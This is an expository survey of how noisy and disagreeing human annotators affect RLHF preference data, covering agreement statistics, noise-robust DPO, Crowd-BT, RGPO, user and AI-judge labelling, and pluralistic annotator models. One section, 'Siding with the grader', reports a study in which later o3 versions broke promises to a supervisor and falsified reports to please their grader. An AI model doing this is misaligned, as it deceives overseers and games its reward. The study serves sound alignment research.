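### One label per comparison

Most of the methods in the earlier sections rely on several people labelling the same item, but preference data often lack this overlap. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison. For InstructGPT, it hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and again collected only one label for most comparisons to save money.

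The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The comparisons from one ranking are not independent, since someone who misreads the worst of nine replies and ranks it first gets eight of them wrong.

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from their choice, so each comparison had one judge. Early on, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by the quality of their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges too, and did not filter them by agreement. With so few people, one person's taste can noticeably affect the reward model.

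Newer data sets often combine older ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs of replies, mostly from more than 40 public sources. People used search engines and other tools to check a small part, and language models relabelled much more. Each record contains a conversation, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, but doesn't identify the annotator, so anyone who receives the data in this form can't estimate each annotator's error rate. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers select annotators and combine their judgements.

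Where researchers did collect overlapping labels, they measured agreement:

| Data | Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | annotators with each other | 72% |
| Summaries, 2020 | annotators with researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | screened contractors with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | unscreened contractors with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
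| Safe RLHF, 2023 | crowdworkers, on helpfulness alone | 69.0% |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | crowdworkers, on safety alone | 66.5% |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | crowdworkers, on one overall preference | 61.7% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the agreement in these figures is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's screening evidently did not raise agreement, although it was partly meant to find people sensitive to different groups' preferences. The last three rows, from *Safe RLHF* (2023), suggest that some disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. When they must weigh helpfulness against safety in a single judgement, they can disagree about how much each matters even if they agree on how helpful and how safe the answers are.

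An agreement rate isn't enough to tell how many labels are wrong. If every comparison has a correct answer and annotators err independently at the same rate, an agreement of 72.6% means that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. But agreement would be the same if nobody made mistakes and, in every pair, 84% of people preferred one reply to the other.

The work on summaries offers some evidence that mistakes play a large part in disagreement between annotators. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some may have given way, but discussion can also bring up errors that one person missed.

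Majority voting, which needs several labels per comparison, can help more than agreement rates suggest. On summaries with enough labels, single annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. Independent errors would produce figures close to these. If annotators and researchers are each right 83% of the time, a vote of three annotators is right 92% of the time but agrees with a researcher only 78% of the time. The five-point gain in agreement could therefore mean that voting halved the error rate.

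### Adding and removing noise

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on about 8,700 comparisons in which people had graded their preference on a seven-point scale. They replaced some of the grades with random ones. A random grade favours the wrong reply about three times in seven, so replacing half of the grades reverses only about 21% of the comparisons. These are the scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better reply:

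| Grades replaced | Comparisons reversed (approx.) | Overall | Difficult chat questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% |

In the last row the labels contain no information, and the overall score is close to guessing. Every other row would still produce the correct ranking with unlimited data. With the amount of data used here, reversing about a fifth of the comparisons lowered the score by almost nine points overall but by only two on safety, where the better reply is probably more obvious.

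Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, which moves a grade one step up or down the scale. It made little difference, even when it affected every grade. But steps up and down were equally likely, so the noise favoured no particular kind of reply, and the experiment gives no evidence about the effect of a taste that annotators share.

Most noise experiments pick a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the chosen and rejected replies, the standard procedure described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two replies compare. If so, real errors form patterns that a reward model can learn, and random swaps probably underestimate the harm they do.

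Human annotators can do worse than chance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the known reward in tasks where a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one data set and 55% in another. Random choices would contradict it half the time, so people may have been judging something other than what the reward measures.

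Removing noise from real data can help a lot. In an early version of their project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their starting model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. Their final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. The average rose to 88.6% when they also reversed the labels on pairs their checks had rejected and added those pairs to the training data. Many of the rejected labels must therefore have been backwards, not just uncertain.

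The quality of the checking mattered too. Starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0, they compared three ways for people to check additional data:

| What the annotators had | Gain |
|---|---|
| the conversation and two replies only | 0.4 |
| also a description of the task and what a good reply needs | 1.1 |
| also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a different set of comparisons for each method, and the sets alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points. The first gain could therefore be due to chance, but the third is too large for that. Tools may also correct errors that extra votes would not. If 25 people don't know the right dose, they can all pick the wrong reply, while one person with a search engine can look up the dose.

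The checked data also reduced the influence of style. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 49.3% when trained on the group's earlier data and 86.5% when trained on the new data.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) removed noise without further human work. They trained small language models on a minority of the human labels and had them label the remaining comparisons. Training a larger model on only the most confident 30% of these labels gave better results than training it on human labels for all the remaining comparisons. Like the classifiers in the previous section, a small model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

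However, the small model can also learn a shared taste and apply it with confidence. Afzali and colleagues used another reward model to judge the results, so their test would not detect a shared taste that this second model had also learned. They also report single training runs.

### Noise-robust DPO

If a developer knows the flip rate, it can correct the loss. Noise-robust DPO, which Afzali and colleagues credit to Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), replaces the loss for each comparison with

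[(1 − ε) × (loss for the label) − ε × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε).

With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the first loss minus 0.33 times the second. If A is the correct choice, and a and b are the losses for choosing A and B, the corrected loss is 1.33a − 0.33b in the 80% of cases where the label is right and 1.33b − 0.33a in the other 20%. On average the b terms cancel and leave a, the loss for a clean label. The model therefore learns a 90% preference correctly even though it appears as 74% in the labels.

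The correction works only on average. For a single comparison, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model assigns the given label a higher probability, whether or not that label is correct. A network that can memorise individual comparisons may therefore need early stopping even more than with ordinary DPO.

The method also assumes one flip rate for everyone. Suppose Ana flips 5% of her answers and Ben flips 35%. If the company assigns comparisons at random and each labels half, the average rate is 20% and the correction is right on average, although it gives Ben's labels as much weight as Ana's. Now suppose Ben labels all the medical questions and Ana all the programming ones. Where the real preference is 90%, Ben's labels show 62%, which the method corrects to only 70%. Ana's labels show 86%, which it corrects to 110%, an impossible probability, so the model's margin keeps growing.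 Separate rates for each annotator would avoid this if the data record who gave each label.

The correction makes errors worse when they come from a taste that annotators share. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators choose a long, inaccurate reply. Noise-robust DPO treats some of the other 40% of choices as random flips and raises the preference for the inaccurate reply to 67%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* instead uses a neural network to estimate a flip probability for each comparison, so it can represent errors that depend on the replies. But as with confusion matrices that depend on the item, we can't tell from the labels alone whether a preference for long replies is a mistake or what people want.

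### Siding with the grader

In the length example, the language model finds the reward model's faults by trial and error. A model that has learned to predict what its grader rewards could exploit those faults more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning encourages this.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

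The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions, so its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

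The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. The balance changed much less in conflicts between two other parties, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents. But the increase was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

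The documents described an automated grader for code, not a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect. If RLHF does, annotators' shared tastes become more dangerous. A model that has learned that its grader rewards confident answers could apply that knowledge to new subjects, including ones where the annotators would have noticed the answer was wrong.

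## Estimating annotator reliability in preference data

To correct for each annotator's flip rate, a company has to estimate it, usually without knowing the correct answers and often with only one label per comparison.

### One reliability per annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, worked on an earlier version of the problem. Annotators compare pairs drawn from a fixed set of items, such as documents, and the aim is to rank the whole set. In their model, Crowd-BT, each item has a score s, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that A is truly preferred to B. Annotator m reports the true preference with probability ηₘ and the opposite one otherwise, so

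P(m picks A over B) = ηₘ σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − ηₘ) σ(s_B − s_A).

The flip rate from noise-robust DPO is 1 − ηₘ, now with a separate value for each annotator.

Suppose A's lead over B corresponds to a 90% preference for A. An annotator with η = 0.9 picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An annotator with η = 0.5 picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so those answers don't affect the ranking. An annotator with η = 0.2 picks A only 26% of the time. Their vote for A is therefore evidence for B, and Crowd-BT in effect reverses it. Such an annotator may be malicious, or may have picked the easier text when asked for the harder one.

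A two-class confusion matrix has two free parameters, but one is enough here if the company shows the items in random order and the order doesn't influence the answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan et al., 2025) shows that an annotator then has the same accuracy, η, on both classes. Someone who always clicks on the left violates the second condition, but picks each item half the time, so their η is about one half.

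As with swapped classes, the labels can't rule out an upside-down ranking, in which every score is reversed and every η becomes 1 − η. Chen and colleagues normally start by treating every annotator as perfect. They tested this on 100 items and 4,000 simulated labels, and also tried starting from each annotator's accuracy on five comparisons with known answers. These are the shares of item pairs in the correct order:

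| Average reliability | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts as perfect | Crowd-BT, five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

In the last row, most annotators are wrong more often than right, and the default start leads to the upside-down ranking. Five known answers per annotator are enough to fix this. In the 50% row, reliable and reversed annotators balance out, so the good result from the default start is probably partly luck.

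The gain on real data was smaller. On a crowdsourcing platform, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents, choosing the text that was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 66.9%, so keeping the raw labels was again better. These annotators were known to be fairly good, which left less to correct. Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect, probably because it had too little data on each annotator, at most 40 comparisons.

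Chen and colleagues also let the algorithm choose which annotator to ask about which pair. An algorithm that looks only for informative pairs may keep sending them to bad annotators, so theirs spends some of the budget on testing the annotators. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost. This accuracy is modest, because the best was 69.8% and 90% of that is about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

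### From documents to chatbot replies

Each document appeared in about 52 comparisons, so its score connected the answers of many people, whereas a chatbot reply often appears in only one comparison. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues describes a natural extension in which a network computes each score from the item's content. For preference data, that network is the reward model. The loss for a label is the negative logarithm of the Crowd-BT probability, with reward scores in place of s, which amounts to adding a crowd layer for comparisons.

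In the example of the two replies about a medicine, the reward model already gives the correct reply a 90% chance of being preferred, but Ben picks the dangerous one. If his η is 0.65, the model gives his answer a probability of 0.65 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 38%, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is about one thirteenth as large as in ordinary training. The loss for a label from Ben also stays between 0.43 and 1.05, however confident the network becomes, whereas the noise-robust DPO loss has no lower bound.

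Joint training still can't easily distinguish careless annotators from close comparisons. If Ana often picks the less popular reply, either may be the reason. Comparisons with an obvious answer help to separate the two, because a careful annotator should almost never get them wrong.

Crowd-BT assumes that annotators make mistakes as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, cites two 2026 papers that instead give each judge a *discrimination* αₘ, which in its simplest form multiplies the difference in scores: σ(αₘ(s_A − s_B)). When 60% of careful people prefer A, an annotator with η = 0.8 picks A 56% of the time and one with α = 0.5 picks it 55% of the time. When 99% prefer A, they pick it 79% and 91% of the time. The first annotator behaves like someone who sometimes clicks without reading, while the second behaves like someone who reads everything but misses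 fine differences. A company with both kinds of annotator would need to estimate both η and α, and would probably need many labels per person to tell the two apart.

### Confusion matrices with ties

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene model to preference data that has several labels per comparison. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has five steps:

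1. Convert each annotator's answer to "first is better", "tie" or "second is better".
2. Use EM to estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator and the probability of each true label.
3. Give each comparison its most probable label, and discard the ties, because DPO needs a winner.
4. Score each annotator's reliability as the average of the diagonal of their matrix.
5. Multiply each comparison's DPO loss by a weight that grows with the agreement among annotators who chose a side, counting reliable annotators more.

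For the last step, let P be the reliability-weighted share of votes for the first reply. The agreement score is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how much agreement matters.

Suppose three annotators with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 prefer the first reply, and a fourth with a reliability of 0.4 prefers the second. Then P = 2.0/2.4 = 0.83 and s = 0.35, and with the default λ = 1 the weight is 0.67. An even split gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. As written, the formula changes the weights only moderately, and an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

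An annotator who always recognises the better reply but never declares a tie gets a reliability score of only 0.67, because their diagonal entries are 1, 0 and 1. That is close to the average of 0.65 that Huang and colleagues found in their larger crowd, so a middling score may reflect reluctance to call ties rather than poor judgement.

They used two data sets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them experts, with four labels per comparison. HelpSteer2's disagreement collection has 11,824 comparisons. The models were Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two benchmarks measured the results. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions. In both, an AI judge compares the model's replies with those of an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. These are the win rates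 for Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.61% | 30.28% | 36.90% |
| DPO on combined labels, annotators equal | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Same, without low-confidence answers | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| RGPO weights, without its labels | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| RGPO labels, without its weights | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
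| Full RGPO | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Huang and colleagues also added RGPO to SimPO and IPO, two relatives of DPO. Across all three methods, both models, both data sets and all three measures, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results. The four declines were all with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. The biggest gains were with SimPO, but some of them only partly reversed losses that SimPO had caused. Training Llama-3-8B on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and adding RGPO raised it only to 25.6%.

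### Why the training improved

In the table, the new labels alone give 50% to 70% of RGPO's gain over DPO, depending on the measure, while the weights alone lower two of the three win rates. Other results on λ cast doubt on the further improvement that seems to come from adding the weights to the new labels. Huang and colleagues tried six values of λ, and the length-controlled win rate ranged from 36.1% to 39.1%, with no clear trend. The average was 37.4%, almost the same as with the new labels alone, and the Arena-Hard results show the same pattern. The highest length-controlled win rate came from λ = 3, where every comparison gets a weight between 0.50 and 0.66. Using the raw agreement score as the weight, which separates disputed and unanimous comparisons most sharply, gave 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO.

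All six values beat DPO on the length-controlled measure and on Arena-Hard, so the improvement is probably real, though closer to two points than three. But the paper lists a single random seed, and all six are compared with the same DPO baseline, so a baseline run that scored low by chance would inflate all six improvements.

The new labels differ from the old ones mainly in having more ties. Weighting the annotators' answers equally makes 12% of MultiPref comparisons ties, while RGPO makes 29% ties. Annotators' answers vary most when neither reply is better, so EM tends to label disputed comparisons as ties. Suppose each annotator answers "first", "tie" and "second" with probabilities 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 when the first reply is better, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75 when the second is better, and 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 when neither is. Suppose also that the three classes are equally common. If two annotators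 choose the first reply, one chooses the second and one says "tie", the comparison is a tie with probability 56%, and the first reply is better with probability 37%, even though it got the most votes.

RGPO trains on 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons than the baseline. Huang and colleagues count its shorter training time as an advantage, but the time also falls by 19%, so the smaller number of comparisons explains it. Leaving out those comparisons may also explain much of the improvement in win rates, and a company could discard disputed comparisons without estimating anyone's reliability.

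The control in the third row of the table was meant to test whether simple filtering is enough. It removed only the answers that annotators had marked "not confident" or "random guess", which were 1,712 of 41,844 (4%), yet it achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A better control would discard as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

The HelpSteer2 results also point towards filtering. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the answers listed first for a comparison as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on for six positions. The estimated reliabilities of these positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which they take as evidence of real differences in behaviour. But a position may well combine answers from many people, so we can learn little about any one of them from its confusion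 matrix. RGPO still raised the length-controlled win rate of DPO-trained Llama-3-8B from 28.8% to 31.8%, about as much as it did on MultiPref, which does identify its annotators.

The reliability scores are also a poor basis for dismissing annotators. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons. A prior like the one used for the anaesthetists would make such scores less extreme.

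### Users who judge their own conversations

Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better. Users understand their own questions, but may pick either reply just to continue. Nobody else judges the same pair, so the company can't measure agreement between users.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with models of unequal strength. Careful users should then choose the stronger model's reply more often than careless ones. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a careful user prefers the stronger model, and t a user's attentiveness, the share of comparisons on which the user takes care instead of tossing a coin. Then

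P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = ½ + t(μ − ½).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and one who chooses at random 50%. EM estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and the company keeps the labels of those who seem most attentive.

The choices alone don't determine both t and μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with t = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons, but with 50 comparisons and a μ of 0.74, the standard error is about six percentage points. Their main analysis assumes that μ is the same for all users. If it isn't, someone who asks easy questions that both models answer well, or who likes the weaker model's style, will look careless.

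In their experiments, a reward model made the choices for 400 simulated users, with coin tosses mixed in, and each user judged 50 pairs. Cai and Li trained a model with DPO on all the labels, then on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In the last column they filtered by the users' true attentiveness. These are the trained model's win rates against its untrained version:

| μ | All users | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
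|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, users' choices don't show how attentive they are, so filtering doesn't help. The simulated users were careless in just the way the method assumes, so these gains are probably near the upper end of what the method would achieve with real users. Another drawback is that users would sometimes get a reply from a deliberately weaker model.

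### Checking and paying annotators

A company that employs its annotators can check their work during data collection by having an expert label some of the same comparisons. Liu and colleagues show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this is inefficient when preferences are close. If 60% of careful people prefer the first reply, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if the annotator answered at random. If 90% prefer it, they agree 82% of the time. On three of four preference data sets, even an ideal test using the true preference probabilities would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator. A company that can pay for that many expert labels could reasonably hire the experts as annotators instead.

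Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some comparisons twice. Suppose a careful annotator repeats their choice 95% of the time. Someone who takes care on only 80% of comparisons and chooses at random on the rest will repeat their choice 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. About 100 repeated comparisons are enough to tell these two annotators apart fairly reliably. The test works even if an annotator's taste is unusual.

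Testing whether annotators make the same choice when they see a pair of replies twice assumes that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer reply passes perfectly without reading either. Swapping the two replies on the second showing would expose people who always click on the left, but not those who always pick the longer reply.

The company can also tie pay to the results of the checks. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured consistency. In their model, annotators weigh pay against effort, and the company sees only the n checked comparisons. The company therefore does worse than it would if it observed quality perfectly. This shortfall shrinks as 1/√(n log n) with the bonus but as 1/n with steadily rising pay, and no contract makes it shrink faster than 1/n. Quadrupling the number of checks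 cuts the shortfall to about a half with the bonus and a quarter with steadily rising pay. The bonus mainly motivates people close to the threshold, because someone almost sure to pass gains little from extra care.

These rates are proved for idealised annotators, and they depend on what the checks measure. If the company pays for consistency, an annotator can earn full pay with almost no effort by always choosing the longer reply. That would add a preference for length that the data may not have had before. Including comparisons in which the shorter reply is clearly better would help to catch annotators who do this.

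### Panels of AI judges

Companies increasingly use language models as annotators, often several at once. Each annotator can label every item, so the Dawid–Skene model has plenty of data for estimating each confusion matrix. But the annotators' errors tend to overlap, which biases EM's estimates.

Kohli compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting for the nine-model panel described earlier. The first two tasks ask how two sentences relate, the third asks which of two explanations fits a story better, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot replies is better. These are the accuracies:

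| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The confusion matrices made no difference on the preference task, and on the other three the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.8. The best single judge beat both methods on three tasks, though identifying that judge requires known answers. Weights that account for correlations between judges did better than voting on RewardBench but worse on AlphaNLI, even though Kohli used known answers to set them.

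It is hard to assemble a panel of judges that make different errors. On MNLI, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Dropping one judge improved the vote in six of nine cases. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges.

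*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, compares the majority vote of eight AI judges with the human label (first, second or tie). The two matched on 47.9% of items in one condition and 50.4% in the other, while guessing would match on about a third. A single small model trained on human preferences did significantly better in both conditions. For a company trying to predict such preferences, a modest set of human labels would probably be more useful than additional AI judges.

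Ai and colleagues, by contrast, report that weighting model judges by their estimated accuracy consistently beat majority voting, including on UltraFeedback, a preference data set. They estimate each model's accuracy from how its answers correlate with the others' and convert it into a log-odds weight. Their main theory assumes that the models err independently, but they also extend it to models that don't. Weighting may have helped here and not in Kohli's tests because the judges' errors overlapped to different degrees.

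When judges give scores instead of choosing between two replies, the confusion matrices themselves become a problem. On a five-point scale, each judge's matrix has 20 free numbers, and Ahn points out that evaluation sets with human ratings often have only a few hundred items. AGORA replaces the matrix with one reliability and four thresholds per judge:

P(judge m gives a score above k) = σ(αₘθ − βₘₖ),

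where θ is the item's unknown quality, k runs from 1 to 4, and a lenient judge has low thresholds βₘₖ. This uses five numbers instead of 20 because it relies on the order of the scores, which Dawid and Skene's model ignores. Ahn proves that their method needs several times as many items for the same accuracy, even when both models are correct. On three benchmarks, AGORA's combined scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other score-combining methods tested. The advantage mostly disappears for preference comparisons, where a matrix has only two free numbers, or six with ties. AGORA also assumes that judges err independently once an item's quality is given, so a panel that shares a taste for long answers would mislead it too.

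## What annotator models cannot correct in human feedback

The methods described so far assume that every comparison has one true answer. Huang and colleagues state this assumption in their work on preference data, and add that the true preference is a statistical summary of conflicting judgements and need not be objectively correct. The formulas are the same under either reading, so an annotator who often disagrees with the summary gets a low reliability score, whether the cause is carelessness or a different opinion.

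### Seven annotators against three

Suppose ten annotators label 1,000 chatbot replies without making any accidental errors. Seven label 200 replies harmful. The other three label the same 200 harmful, plus 400 more that mock people's religion, which the seven consider acceptable. The two groups therefore disagree on 40% of the replies.

A majority vote always returns the labels of the seven. So does EM, which starts from the vote shares and moves to the majority's labels within a few rounds. It estimates that the seven are always right and that the three are right 60% of the time. Its estimates for the three are a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%, so a company would conclude that these annotators are overcautious.

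The three also agree with one another on every reply. If they were making independent mistakes, any two of them would agree on only half of the replies that the seven call harmless. The three therefore have something in common, but as with the annotator who copied a colleague, the labels don't show whether it is a value or a mistake.

The voted labels also become erratic when each reply gets fewer labels. If the company sends each reply to three of the ten annotators at random, the smaller group holds the majority on 18% of the panels. Similar jokes about religion then get opposite labels, depending on who judged them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority labels for hate speech can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent.

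### Predicting each annotator's answer

Their alternative doesn't use a true label. A shared network processes the text, and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's answer, so each annotator can have a different view of each text. The crowd layer also has a part for each annotator, but it converts a single prediction of the true label into everyone's answers.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. Predicting each annotator's label and taking the majority of the 18 predictions gave an F1 of 59.5, against 57.3 for a network trained on majority labels. The gain came from fewer false alarms, which raised precision from 49.5% to 59.0%. But the share of hateful posts found fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, so a company that cares most about missed harm might prefer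 the network trained on majority labels.

The method did better on only two of the six emotions that 82 people had labelled in Reddit posts. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and the emotions were rare, so some output layers had no positive examples to learn from. Among the 53 annotators with over 1,000 labels each, the method did better on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

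Agreement with the majority is an odd test for a method meant to capture more than the majority view. The spread of the method's predictions is more relevant, and it matched real disagreement better than the ordinary network's confidence did. A company could send posts whose predictions vary widely to a human moderator.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys ways to do this when thousands of people each give a few labels. Many of these methods represent each annotator as a short list of learned numbers, so that one person's labels also help predict those of people with similar habits. *Agreement-Based Clustering to Model Annotator Perspectives in Subjective NLP Tasks* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one predictor per group. It reports better results than both majority voting and one model per annotator. In the example, this method should separate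 the seven from the three without anyone specifying that religion was the issue.

### Predicting the spread of preferences

A reward model's scores tend not to show where annotators disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators score each reply from 1 to 5. They combined the annotators' scores into a single score per reply. On pairs where the annotators agreed, the model's scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average. On pairs where each reply was strongly preferred by at least one annotator, the average difference was 1.34. Training a language model on such rewards would push it towards one of the two replies nearly as strongly on disputed pairs as on clear ones.

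One remedy is to train the reward model on every annotator's label and have it predict a distribution of scores for each reply. The distribution distinguishes a reply that everyone finds adequate from one that half of the annotators love and half dislike, even when the average scores are the same. This raised the AUC for telling disputed pairs of replies from agreed ones by 0.16. The developer can then reduce the influence of disputed pairs, or train the language model to ask what the user wants.

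Even knowing exactly how many people prefer each reply may not yield a usable score. Suppose all annotators are consistent and make no mistakes, and a third of them rank three replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, the Bradley–Terry formula would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

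*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that a more detailed representation of the replies can make this problem worse. A crude reward model can't distinguish some replies, so it misses the preference cycles among them. A finer one fits individual preferences better but also picks up more cycles, which no score can fit. In the paper's experiments, a representation of intermediate size often fitted best. The same trade-off applies to DPO.

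### Deciding whose judgements count

A company that can predict every annotator's answer still has to choose one reply to send the user. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the company makes this choice explicit. As Coyne describes it, the company decides which people or groups should determine the result and in what proportions, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. In the example, the company could give the three annotators half of the jury seats instead of 30%, perhaps because the jokes are about their own religion.

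A model that predicts every annotator's answers also predicts their mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) separates mistakes from differences between groups by assuming that each item has one true label per group. It assumes that an annotator either gives their own group's label or answers without regard to it, and it estimates how often each annotator does one or the other. The three annotators would then count as accurate members of their group, while a member who clicked at random would not.

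A test of NUTMEG used 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method stayed accurate for the majority but got more of the minority's labels wrong. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes each item has a single true label.

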